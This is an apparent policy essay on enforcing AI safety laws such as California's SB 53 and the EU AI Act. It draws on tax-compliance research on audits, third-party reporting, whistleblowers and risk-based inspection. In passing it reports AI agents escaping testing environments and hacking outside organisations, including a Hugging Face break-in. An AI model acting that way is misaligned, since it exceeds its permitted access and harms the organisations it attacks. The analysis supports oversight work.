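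The grades also don't separate compliant developers from defectors. OpenAI has the second-highest grade but faces the most detailed allegations of breaking SB 53. Anthropic has the highest grade but is the clearest example of an avoider. Mistral has the lowest grade but has made few promises that it could be shown to have broken.

A better method would track whether each company gained market share after weakening its safeguards, much as Bajgar and colleagues followed multinationals after the EU's reporting rule. But their study covered many groups of companies over 15 years, while the index covers nine companies and has appeared only four times. Between the last two editions, xAI's grade fell and Meta's rose. One successful model could change either company's market share more than its safety policy plausibly would.

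For the example company, with $20 billion in revenue and a new model that adds 5%, a week's head start like the one Google may have had with Deep Think would be worth at most $19 million in revenue. If the safeguards for a model like GPT-5.3-Codex had taken 30 days to build, skipping them would have been worth about $82 million, against a maximum fine of $1 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether building them would have delayed the release at all. xAI's gain is even harder to estimate, because making its model more honest might have taken a few days of extra training or might have made it worse at coding.

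The Hugging Face break-in is the one case in which the developer visibly lost money. OpenAI paused some of its training and research, spent heavily on monitoring and now faces a lawsuit. The penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so counting 80 losses of control would bring at most $200,000, while counting a million misled customers could in theory bring $2.5 billion. The state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop its risky testing, and an order that delayed the next model could easily cost more than a fine.

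## Why do most taxpayers comply when audits are rare?

In the deterrence model, a tax office that audits one return in a hundred should deter hardly anyone, yet Americans pay about 85% of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time. Most of them have little choice, because their employers and banks have already told the tax office what they earned, so it can spot a false return without an audit. Some people would pay even if nobody could check, but the evidence suggests they are a minority.

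### Employers, banks and invoices

Taxpayers cheat much less on income the tax office can see. According to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), Americans misreport only 1% of their wages, which employers report to the agency and withhold tax from. The rate is 6% for income that a third party reports without withholding tax, and 55% for income with little or no outside reporting, such as a self-employed plumber's. These rates come from returns for 2014 to 2016 and remain the latest because the IRS has delayed its next update (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*).

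The audit rate understates a wage earner's chance of being caught, because the IRS can compare every return with the employer's form by computer. If that comparison catches 95% of false returns, and a cheat who is caught repays the tax plus a 75% penalty, someone who evades $300 has a 95% chance of paying $525. The expected payment is $499, which is more than the $300 evaded.

These rates compare different people, though, and someone who wants to cheat may choose self-employment for that reason. Henrik Kleven and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), an experiment with the Danish tax agency. The agency audited about half of a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers without warning. Auditors found that people had evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income reported by third parties and roughly 40% of self-reported income. Third parties reported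 about 95% of all income, so overall evasion was about 2%.

The agency then sent letters threatening some taxpayers with an audit the next year. The letters led them to declare more of the income that only they reported, but not more of the income that third parties reported, because they were already declaring almost all of it.

Businesses can report on each other too. Under a value added tax (VAT), a firm pays tax on its sales and deducts the tax its suppliers charged. A Chilean bakery that buys a million pesos of flour at the 19% rate can deduct 190,000 pesos, but only if it has the mill's invoice. The bakery therefore insists on one, and the mill can't safely hide the sale. A customer who buys bread can't deduct the tax and has no such reason to ask for a receipt, so the bakery's own sales are easier to hide.

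Pomeranz (2013), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested whether the paper trail from VAT invoices deters evasion. The Chilean tax authority sent more than 100,000 randomly chosen firms letters warning of a higher chance of an audit. VAT payments rose at once, but the effect was much weaker on sales between firms than on sales to consumers, even within the same firm. Invoices make evasion easier to prove, so if firms had been hiding both kinds of sale equally, the threat should have had more effect on sales between firms, which have invoices. The weaker response suggests firms were already declaring most of those sales.

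A second experiment showed how the paper trail spreads compliance. Pomeranz had the tax authority warn a random half of a group of firms suspected of evasion that an audit was coming. The warned firms' suppliers then paid more VAT, presumably because the warned firms started demanding proper invoices. The warned firms' customers did not pay more.

Most Chilean firms kept these records in handwritten books, which the authority saw only during an audit. The invoices therefore deterred evasion only because an inspector might read them. Pomeranz's second group was already part of the same invoice system but evaded taxes until the authority announced the audits.

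Buyer reporting also works better when it is easy. In Kotakorpi and colleagues' Finnish market experiment, nearly all sellers were honest when buyers could report their purchases for free. When reporting cost buyers something, they reported fewer purchases and the share of honest sellers fell to 64%, still far higher than when only sellers reported.

### Collecting the tax first

Withholding goes further than reporting because the third party sends in part of the tax before the taxpayer gets the money. Brockmeyer and Hernandez (2022), in *Taxation, Information and Withholding*, found that this matters a great deal, although standard theory predicts that it shouldn't if the tax office already has the information and the taxpayer can claim back any excess.

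In Costa Rica, card companies report shops' card sales to the tax authority and withhold a small part of each payment as an advance on sales tax. In 2011 the government changed the formula for firms' withholding rates, which raised the rate for some firms but not others. The tax rate and the reporting rules stayed the same. Where the withholding rate doubled, firms' sales tax payments rose by 32% relative to the unaffected firms, and total sales tax revenue rose by 8%.

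About half of the increase came from firms that never claimed back what the card companies had withheld. The other half came from firms that declared more tax, mainly by claiming smaller deductions for their purchases. Brockmeyer and Hernandez think the larger withholding made these firms believe the authority was watching them more closely, although the audit rate had not changed.

An equivalent for AI would make the developer prove compliance before it could profit from a model. A regulator might require a $50 million deposit with each major release and return it once an outside evaluator confirmed that the developer had run the tests it promised. A developer that skipped them would lose the deposit even if no one discovered the violation. But a card company can calculate the amount to withhold from the price of a sale, whereas an evaluator has to judge whether a test was good enough. Careful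 developers would also have money tied up while they waited.

### When the tax office sees only half the books

Profit is revenue minus costs, and third parties often report only the revenue. Ecuador's tax authority notified firms that had declared less revenue than other records showed. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (*Dodging the Taxman*) found that the firms raised their declared revenue, but for each extra dollar they also declared 96 cents more in costs.

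A firm that admitted to $100,000 of hidden revenue would therefore typically have added $96,000 of costs, leaving only $4,000 of extra taxable profit. At a 25% tax rate, the correction would have raised $1,000 instead of $25,000. Some of those costs may have been real, since a firm that hides a sale may also hide what it spent on it, but for most firms this is unlikely to explain such a close match.

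### Who can see what an AI developer does?

Employers are a good source of information about workers' income because they know exactly what they paid, can deduct the wages from their own taxable profit, and have to report them to the tax authority anyway. No one outside a frontier AI developer is in quite the same position to report on it.

| Observer | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
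| Chip makers | How many chips they sold, and to whom | Who uses the chips after a resale or rental, and for what |
| Cloud providers | The computing time and power each customer uses | The customer's safety tests, and computing done elsewhere |
| Outside evaluators | How a model behaves in their own tests | Models and records the developer doesn't share |
| Business customers | Faults in the released product | Training, internal models and unpublished test results |
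| Employees | Skipped tests, internal warnings and unreported incidents | Work on teams they don't belong to |

The best-developed proposals concern cloud providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that providers calculate each customer's total computing by multiplying together the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. Providers would check the result against their billing records and report it twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls.

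For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would reach the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A twice-yearly report could arrive five months after the training run ended, too late to stop it but soon enough to show that the developer had trained a model it hadn't disclosed.

A developer could also split the work among several providers, each of which would see only a part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns of this and says that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when the training is spread out. Measuring power use instead would not solve the problem, because a climate simulation can draw power in much the same way. A tax office can easily handle people with two jobs because it adds up the forms from both employers. An AI regulator could add up a developer's computing use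 in the same way if every provider reported to it and it knew which companies belonged to the same owner.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore proposes borrowing the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. Large cloud providers would verify each customer's identity, record what it planned to build and confirm that it met safety regulations. The last requirement is optimistic, because a cloud provider can count chips but can't judge whether a test for biological weapons was sound.

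Cloud reports would therefore help most against developers that hide a large training run or falsely claim to be below a threshold. They would help much less against a well-known developer that skips a promised test, because everyone already knows its models are covered.

Some developers also have no independent provider to report on them. Google designs its own AI chips and trains its models in its own data centres, and xAI built the data centres it trains in. They are much like self-employed taxpayers, who report their own income. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and Google, but both have invested in it and would lose money if a regulator delayed its models. Pomeranz's invoices work because the buyer gains by overstating the price and the seller by understating it, whereas a cloud provider and its biggest customer usually both want the training run to go ahead.

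Business customers might be more like the Chilean bakery. The EU's AI Act requires a model provider to give documentation to companies that build products on its model. Those companies may need it to meet their own obligations, so they have a reason to insist on it. They can complain to the AI Office if the documentation falls short. But the European Commission requires them to give their names, and a small firm may not want to accuse a supplier it can't replace.

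So far, victims have been better informants than customers. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two others (2026). According to the same article, OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post", according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report. However, victims report only the failures that reach them, and only after the damage has happened.

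Outside evaluators could catch problems earlier, but they depend on the developer for access. In late September OpenAI signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days later it fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny it, and one says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Koch's group helps AI whistleblowers, so it takes their side, and outsiders can't check either account. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

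### Employees as witnesses

Employees know the most about their firm, and economists think this is one reason large firms pay their taxes. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016), Kleven, Claus Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez argue that a large firm can't easily falsify its wage records, because any of the many employees who know the real wages could expose it.

The same arithmetic applies to a skipped safety test. If 20 employees know about it and each has a 3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. If only three know, it is still about 9%, slightly more than the 8.3% needed to deter the $20 billion company from a $50 million violation under the EU's maximum fine, if every report led to that fine. Under California's $1 million maximum, no number of whistleblowers would be enough. The calculation also assumes that employees decide independently,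 but in practice they watch what happens to the first one who speaks.

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers from retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that it covers safety warnings only about risks that reach the law's catastrophic threshold. An OpenAI employee's warning that the hacking test might escape could have fallen short of that threshold, since the break-in hurt nobody. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify. The special protection goes to staff whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents, so a product engineer who notices a problem may not have it.

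California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. An employee who reveals that a company skipped a test promised in its SB 53 framework is therefore fairly safe. But breaking a promise in Anthropic's or OpenAI's separate voluntary documents isn't illegal in itself, so putting a promise there instead of in the framework shields the companies from fines and also makes it riskier for their employees to speak up.

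A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would close much of this gap by protecting AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if it breaks no law. US government employees have had protection on those terms for decades. Congress had not passed the bill when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

The EU opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it, anonymously if they wish, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, so anyone who used the tool in its first eight months lacked that protection.

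Neither California nor the EU pays informants who report violations of their AI rules. The IRS does pay informants, typically giving them 15% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. A 30% share of California's maximum fine would be $300,000. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise it, though the company later backed down. Matching that amount would require larger fines than California's. In the EU, 10% of a $600 million fine would be $60 million, but a reward that large might also attract false accusations.

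### Moving to what nobody reports

The firms in Ecuador responded to a check on their revenue by changing their costs, and AI developers have similar options. A rule that counts only the computing power used in training gives them a reason to improve a model after training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses such improvements, including those from letting a model use far more computing power on each task. A developer could stay below a training threshold and still sell a dangerous ability to customers who pay for enough computing.

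Cloud providers could look for unusually heavy use of this kind, but it may not stand out among millions of ordinary jobs, and inspecting customers' activity more closely raises privacy objections. Reporting each customer's total computing, as in the export-control proposal, would leave less room for the shift because the total includes use as well as training. But it would also cover many companies that run ordinary software on the same chips.

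Safety tests are a closer parallel to the padded costs. Suppose an evaluator or a whistleblower reveals that a developer skipped a promised test of its model's hacking ability. The developer can then run the test but give the model little time and few tools, and report a low score. The public record improves, as the Ecuadorean firms' declared revenue did, but the risk hardly changes. To prevent this, a regulator would need to know how the developer ran the test as well as the result. An evaluator or an employee has that information, but a cloud provider doesn't.

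Each new reporting duty is therefore most effective when it covers something the developer can't easily offset elsewhere. A developer can easily adjust its score on a test it designed and ran itself, but would find it hard to fake a release date or its total computing bill.

### People who pay anyway

Some taxpayers comply even when nobody checks. Members of the Protestant Church in Bavaria owe a small local church tax, which the church had historically not tried to enforce. In *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, Nadja Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) compared payments with what people owed and found that about one in five paid in full. Many of them paid exactly the right amount, which looks more like a sense of duty than generosity.

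Some church members then received letters threatening audits. Payments rose, and people who had already been paying didn't become less willing to pay. That is reassuring for lawmakers who worry that penalties would spoil a culture of voluntary safety work, though church members who owe small sums are very different from AI companies with billion-dollar models. Relying on goodwill alone still looks risky, since four in five members paid the church less than they owed.

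Other people comply only if they think others do. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked students how much they would put into a shared fund for each amount the others might contribute. About half gave more when others gave more, and nearly a third gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Most of those who gave more when others did still gave slightly less than the others, which is enough to make cooperation decay over time. If two developers each did 90% as much testing as the other had done for its previous model, after ten rounds they would be doing about a third of the testing they started with.

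OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said openly that their safeguards may depend on what rivals do, so it is reasonable to think that some developers comply more readily when others do. For them, reliable news that rivals are complying is useful in itself. Third-party reports can supply it, so they may do more good than their effect on detection alone would suggest. They could also do harm if they mainly revealed that a rival had cheated for a year without punishment.

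### Would customers punish a careless developer?

Customers could enforce a rule by refusing to buy from companies that break it. Razen and Kupfer (2021) tested this with 144 students in Innsbruck in *The Effect of Tax Transparency on Consumer and Firm Behavior*. In each market, four firms bought a good for 200, resold it to four consumers, and owed 20% of their revenue in tax. Two of the four firms could choose to avoid the tax. A firm that paid had to charge at least 250 to break even, so an avoider could undercut it. The experimenters multiplied the tax revenue by five and shared it among everyone in the market.

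| What the market could see | Decisions to pay the tax | Extra profit from avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who avoided tax | 26% | 33% |
| Which firms avoided tax | 58% | 21% |
| Which firms avoided tax, and what that cost everyone | 74% | 6% |

The rise from 26% to 58% is large and statistically significant, but the further rise to 74% is not significant, because each figure is based on only 120 decisions by a dozen firms. The extra profit from avoiding tax was significant only when nobody could see who was avoiding it.

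Firms in the open markets were more likely to pay tax from the first round, before any customer could react, so they seem to have feared exposure. Customers reacted less than the firms may have expected. They turned down cheaper offers more often only when the screen both named the avoiders and showed what avoidance was costing customers, and the firms they shunned were no more likely to pay in the next round.

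The experiment gave customers an unusually strong motive to support honest firms, because each unit of tax a firm paid returned 0.625 to every person in the market. A company that chooses a safer AI model bears the whole difference in price or quality itself, while almost all of the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe goes to other people. Real shoppers may also be less principled than they claim. Razen and Kupfer describe earlier studies in which people said they would avoid a tax-avoiding company, but when researchers asked others to bid real money for a pen, the maker's tax avoidance did not affect their bids.

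Customers are likely to care more about safety failures that could hurt them directly. A bank has good reason to avoid a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions, and it can require an outside evaluation in the contract. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers make a biological weapon. Published safety grades already let buyers identify the weaker developers, as in the second row of the table. Nobody yet knows how to put a believable figure on the harm each developer's shortcuts do to the public, as in the third row.

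## Whom should an enforcer with few inspectors watch?

Employees, cloud providers and victims can tell a regulator where to look, but an inspector still has to check. Few agencies can inspect every developer thoroughly. Random inspections give careful and careless developers the same odds of a visit, whereas an agency that chooses well can inspect likely cheats more often and spend less time on companies that comply, without hiring anyone.

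### Past offenders

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why most American factories complied with pollution rules most of the time, even though inspectors seldom visited and fines were small. He argued that an agency can get more compliance from a small fine by treating firms differently according to their records.

Suppose complying with a rule costs a firm 10 a year and the law caps the fine at 4. If the agency treats all firms alike, none complies, even with yearly inspections, because the fine is less than the cost of complying. Harrington's scheme splits the firms into two groups. The agency inspects firms in the ordinary group three years in ten, on average, and firms in the watched group every year. A firm caught breaking the rule moves to the watched group and returns to the ordinary group after one compliant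 year.

| What the firm does | Average cost per year | Share of years it complies |
|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 10 | 100% |
| Never complies | 4 | 0% |
| Complies only when watched | 3.2 | 23% |

A firm that complies only when watched breaks the rule for 3.3 years, on average, before an inspector catches it. It then pays one fine of 4 and spends 10 on a compliant year to get out of the watched group, for a total of 14 over 4.3 years, or about 3.2 a year. Never complying costs more, because the firm stays in the watched group and pays 4 every year. The cheapest choice is therefore to comply only when watched, which means complying about 23% of the time. The agency achieves this by inspecting fewer than half of the firms in a typical year.

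The scheme works less well on impatient firms. Complying for a year costs a watched firm 6 more than paying the fine, and the savings come later. In this example, a firm that discounts future money at more than about 17% a year would rather pay the fine every year than comply. A lead of a few months is worth a great deal to frontier developers, so they could easily be that impatient.

The size of the fine also limits how much compliance the scheme can achieve. A firm can break the rule every year and pay 4, so the agency can't make it spend more than 4 a year on average. Since each compliant year costs 10, the firm will comply in at most 40% of years, however the agency arranges the groups. For a company that could gain $50 million a year from a violation and faces California's $1 million maximum fine, the ceiling is 2%.

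An agency with few inspectors can get more compliance by making it expensive to be on its watch list. The US Environmental Protection Agency labels some polluters "high priority violators" and subjects them to closer scrutiny and larger fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated from plants' behaviour that the label is costly to most of them. They calculated that if the agency stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly, with fines held constant, the damage from air pollution would rise by 164%. The figure depends on their model of how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, because the agency has never tried this change.

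An AI regulator could do something similar by reviewing a past offender's models before release. For the example company with $20 billion in revenue, a 30-day delay costs about $41 million in profit. If the regulator catches three violations in ten, a violation worth $50 million becomes unprofitable once the watch list costs the company about $167 million. That is roughly four months of delay, spread over its next few releases. The EU could impose such delays through its power over market access, but SB 53 gives California no such power.

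### What audits do to firms

Tax agencies rarely use Harrington's two groups in their pure form, but most choose whom to audit by risk. The Finnish tax agency keeps its selection rules secret, so *How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?* (Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues, 2024) compares audited firms with similar unaudited ones. The audited firms' reported profits rose by 12% and stayed higher for the five years of the study. The average audit uncovered €24,000 in unpaid tax and brought in another €9,000 through more honest returns in later years.

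Except in criminal cases, Finland adds at most 50% to the tax a cheat owes. By Yitzhaki's condition, this penalty deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 67%, far higher than most small firms face. The lasting improvement therefore suggests that an audit changes a firm's beliefs about how closely the agency is watching it.

Audits also drove some cheats out of business. About 6.4% of audited firms went bankrupt, compared with about 4.6% of the comparison firms, a 39% higher rate. Only firms that the auditors found breaking the rules became more likely to fail. Harju and colleagues conclude that audits probably shift market share from cheats to compliant firms, the opposite of what critics of AI safety rules fear. However, the tax agency may have picked firms that already showed signs of trouble, and some of them might have failed without an audit.

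Audits of the rich bring in the most money. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and two colleagues (2023) found that an extra dollar spent on auditing Americans in the top tenth of incomes raised more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half. Rich people's returns take longer to check, but the extra tax more than makes up for it. People also paid more tax in the years after an audit, which raised at least three times as much as the audit itself. The later gain in Finland was much smaller, partly because that study left out the taxes of the firms' owners.

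An AI regulator should focus its inspections where the most is at stake. For catastrophic risks, that means the few developers with the most capable models, even if they have no record of violations.

Audits can also influence firms that the agency never visits. *Tax Enforcement Spillovers* (Lediga, Riedel and Strohmaier, 2020) studied South African companies that were not audited between 2009 and 2015. When the tax agency audited another business within 100 metres, a company's reported tax rose by about 0.7% on average. The effect faded after about two years and in total raised an estimated 6.5% of what the audits raised directly.

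Only audits that found no extra tax to pay had this effect. Owners may tell their neighbours when they pass an audit and keep quiet when they fail. Or people may follow good examples but not bad ones. Frontier developers watch each other closely, so inspecting one would probably influence the others. If they react like the South African companies, a regulator should publish clean results as well as violations.

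### Comparing a firm with its rivals

A tax agency can also decide which firms to audit by comparing them with their rivals. If four restaurants on a street declare healthy profits and the fifth declares almost none, the fifth is a good one to audit. *The double dividend of relative auditing* (Bayer, 2022) tested such rules in laboratory markets, where a firm's chance of detection depended on how its declared profit compared with its competitor's. The rules reduced evasion and led firms to produce more, which is good for customers.

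An AI regulator could compare how long developers test each model, how much computing power they spend on monitoring, or how many incidents they report. Comparing incident reports would be especially useful because it would make a lack of reports suspicious. If three developers each report a dozen escapes during testing and a fourth reports none, the fourth either has much better security or isn't looking for escapes. An agency that simply visited whoever reported the most incidents would encourage developers to report fewer.

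Comparison fails if all the developers cut their testing together, because none stands out. With so few companies, the average is also a rough guide, and a developer with an unusual but sound method could look guilty. A comparison can therefore justify asking questions, but it is a poor basis for a fine. The effect on output that Bayer found might also be unwelcome here, because a rule that made AI developers compete harder on releases could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

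### Staying just under the line

Many agencies choose whom to watch by size, which gives firms a reason to look small. Spain's tax agency has a special unit for companies with more than €6 million in revenue. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) finds a cluster of companies reporting revenue just below that line, which is evidence that some are dodging the unit. The clustering is strongest in industries whose sales are well documented, where closer monitoring would be most effective. Finnish firms seem to do something similar. After an audit, they reported higher labour costs as well as higher revenue, so they had probably been hiding part of the business to avoid attention.

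The American state AI laws set their cutoff at 10²⁶ training operations, a threshold that now misses many strong models. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic used less than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that the amount was sometimes far lower and that recent gains owe much to better algorithms, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

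This doesn't take Anthropic outside SB 53. The law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the line, and developers keep that status even if their later models are smaller. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another user suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are probably above 10²⁶. If so, Anthropic still has to publish and follow a safety framework, and the law's whistleblower protections still apply.

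However, SB 53 attaches most of its duties to individual models. A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a model above the line, and its incident reports and framework need to cover only such models. Anthropic could therefore sell a Claude model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations without publishing a report, even if the model were more capable than an older one that needed a report. Anthropic could choose to publish one, but California couldn't fine it for not doing so. A new developer with efficient methods might never train a model above the line, and would then have no duties under SB 53.

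Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law, and efficient training saves money regardless of regulation. But the effect on the public is the same either way, and it will grow as methods improve. The same LessWrong user guessed that techniques from 2026 cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third. If that is right, a model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations a year earlier would now need 10²⁶, and slightly better methods would put it outside the law's scope.

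The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵, covers more of these models. McCandlish said that Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than most industry requests for regulation, although Anthropic already produces much of the paperwork that a lower threshold would require.

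Lowering the line to 10²⁵ would help only temporarily, because better methods will let capable models fall below that one too. A more lasting fix would cover a large developer's most capable models however it trained them, so that revenue decides which companies the law covers. Companies can also stay under a revenue line on purpose, as the Spanish ones did, but a fast-growing AI company has much less reason to. It would make no sense for a company that expects to double its sales to hold revenue below $500 million to avoid paying for a $10 million compliance team.

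The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces as it implements SB 53. A state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

### AI enforcement so far

The most active AI enforcer, the EU's AI Office, is small. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's powers took effect in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On August 24 the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, whose company represents such providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office now expects each provider to have signed the Code of Practice or met its requirements in some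 other way, and it asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions.

In October the office turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations in the summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

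*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. The Commission says it is still assessing their replies. It may lack the legal power to act, because the AI Act exempts research and both escapes happened during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt in October. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, a developer could run its most dangerous tests carelessly without risking a fine under the Act.

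In the United States, state attorneys general have done most of the enforcement, using general laws, as in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. California's SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a developer or test its models, so the state's Attorney General depends on published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers.

Enforcers on both sides of the Atlantic reacted to incidents that had already become public. Choosing targets this way takes little work, but it finds skipped tests and hidden warnings only by luck.

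### Would closer checks on signatories punish volunteers?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers under the closest scrutiny in Europe, both signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. They drew that scrutiny because their agents hacked outsiders, and a company that had refused to sign could have faced the same questions. Virkkunen said the office sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

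Even so, signing can make a company easier to punish. A signatory has agreed to specific measures that an inspector can check one by one. A non-signatory can argue that it meets the Act's broader duties in its own way, which is harder to disprove. Suppose the office would prove a given shortcut 30% of the time against a signatory and 10% of the time against a non-signatory, and the fine would be $60 million. Signing then raises the expected fine for each shortcut from $6 million to $18 million, so a careless company would be wise not to sign.

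Keeping careless companies out of the code is a small loss, but careful companies make mistakes too, and signing it exposes them to larger penalties for the same mistake. The office could cancel the difference by inspecting non-signatories three times as often. The Commission's warning to providers outside the code is a step in that direction.

The Commission has already promised signatories lighter paperwork, which is a better reward for signing than fewer inspections. The odds of a surprise inspection should depend on a company's conduct. If signing lowered them, a developer that planned to cheat would sign to get the lighter treatment, since signing is easy.

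### Which designs burden defectors most?

The EU's enforcement powers escalate. 高 lists them in order: the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to correct a problem, and fine the company. It can also have a model taken off the market. A developer that made an honest mistake can fix it at an early step at little cost, while one that resists faces increasingly severe penalties, so escalation puts most of its burden on defectors.

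The ladder's weakness is that it takes time to climb. The break-in happened in July, and the formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic came in October. OpenAI released a new flagship model in November, and a full investigation may not open until January. A developer that expects only advice for its first offence also has little reason to avoid one, and if that offence leads to a disaster, the later steps are useless. An enforcer should therefore skip the lower steps when a company has hidden something or ignored earlier advice, and should base its deadlines on the date of the developer's next release.

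**Lighter checks for a good record.** Harrington's scheme rewards firms for compliance that an inspector has verified, which is much better than rewarding promises. But the firm in the example cheats again as soon as it leaves the watched group. AI models also change so fast that a clean result for last year's model is weak evidence about this year's, which may have new abilities. A good record could reasonably earn a developer fewer forms and longer deadlines, but inspectors should still check its new models.

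**Credit for self-reporting.** Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that an enforcer can offer a discount to violators who confess without weakening deterrence, as long as the reduced fine is close to the average fine they would face by staying silent. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of paying a $600 million fine if it hides a violation worth $50 million. Its average fine for staying silent is $60 million. If the fine for confessing is $55 million, a developer that discovers a violation saves $5 million on average by confessing, and one that plans a violation and then confesses still loses $5 million.

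A bigger discount would be a mistake, because a developer that could confess for $20 million would break the rule and keep $30 million. Under California's $1 million maximum, the fine after a confession would have to be below $100,000 to make confessing worthwhile at the same odds, which leaves little to discount.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies which reported their own violations of American environmental law and promised to police themselves later complied better, and that regulators inspected them less. Companies that report themselves may be better run to begin with, so the self-reporting programme may not have caused the improvement.

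AI regulators have yet to offer developers a comparable deal. Anthropic disclosed its own models' attacks on three organisations, and it now probably faces the same investigation as OpenAI, which spoke up only after its victim did. If the Commission fines both companies, a visibly smaller fine for Anthropic would give the next developer a reason to come forward.

**Outside audits.** An independent auditor adds inspectors that the government doesn't have to hire, but an audit's value depends on who controls it. The research group METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted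 to keep confidential information from helping rivals. That is a fair concern, and METR was at least free to say that evidence had been removed, but readers have to take the conclusions on trust.

Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists verifying safety practices and reporting incidents among their tasks. A careless rival is unlikely to invite anyone in on those terms, so voluntary audits, unlike compulsory ones, mostly burden the companies that need them least.

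Compulsory audits can fail if the company picks and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They reported much more honestly, and their factories then polluted less.

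Illinois has adopted part of that design by banning auditor pay that depends on the findings, but the developer still chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. A state office could assign auditors and charge developers for them. This would cost honest companies no more than the current plan.

Tax agencies audit small firms selectively because there are millions of them, but audit the largest firms often. Frontier AI developers look much more like the largest firms, because there are few of them. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, and a regulator could check every important model they release.

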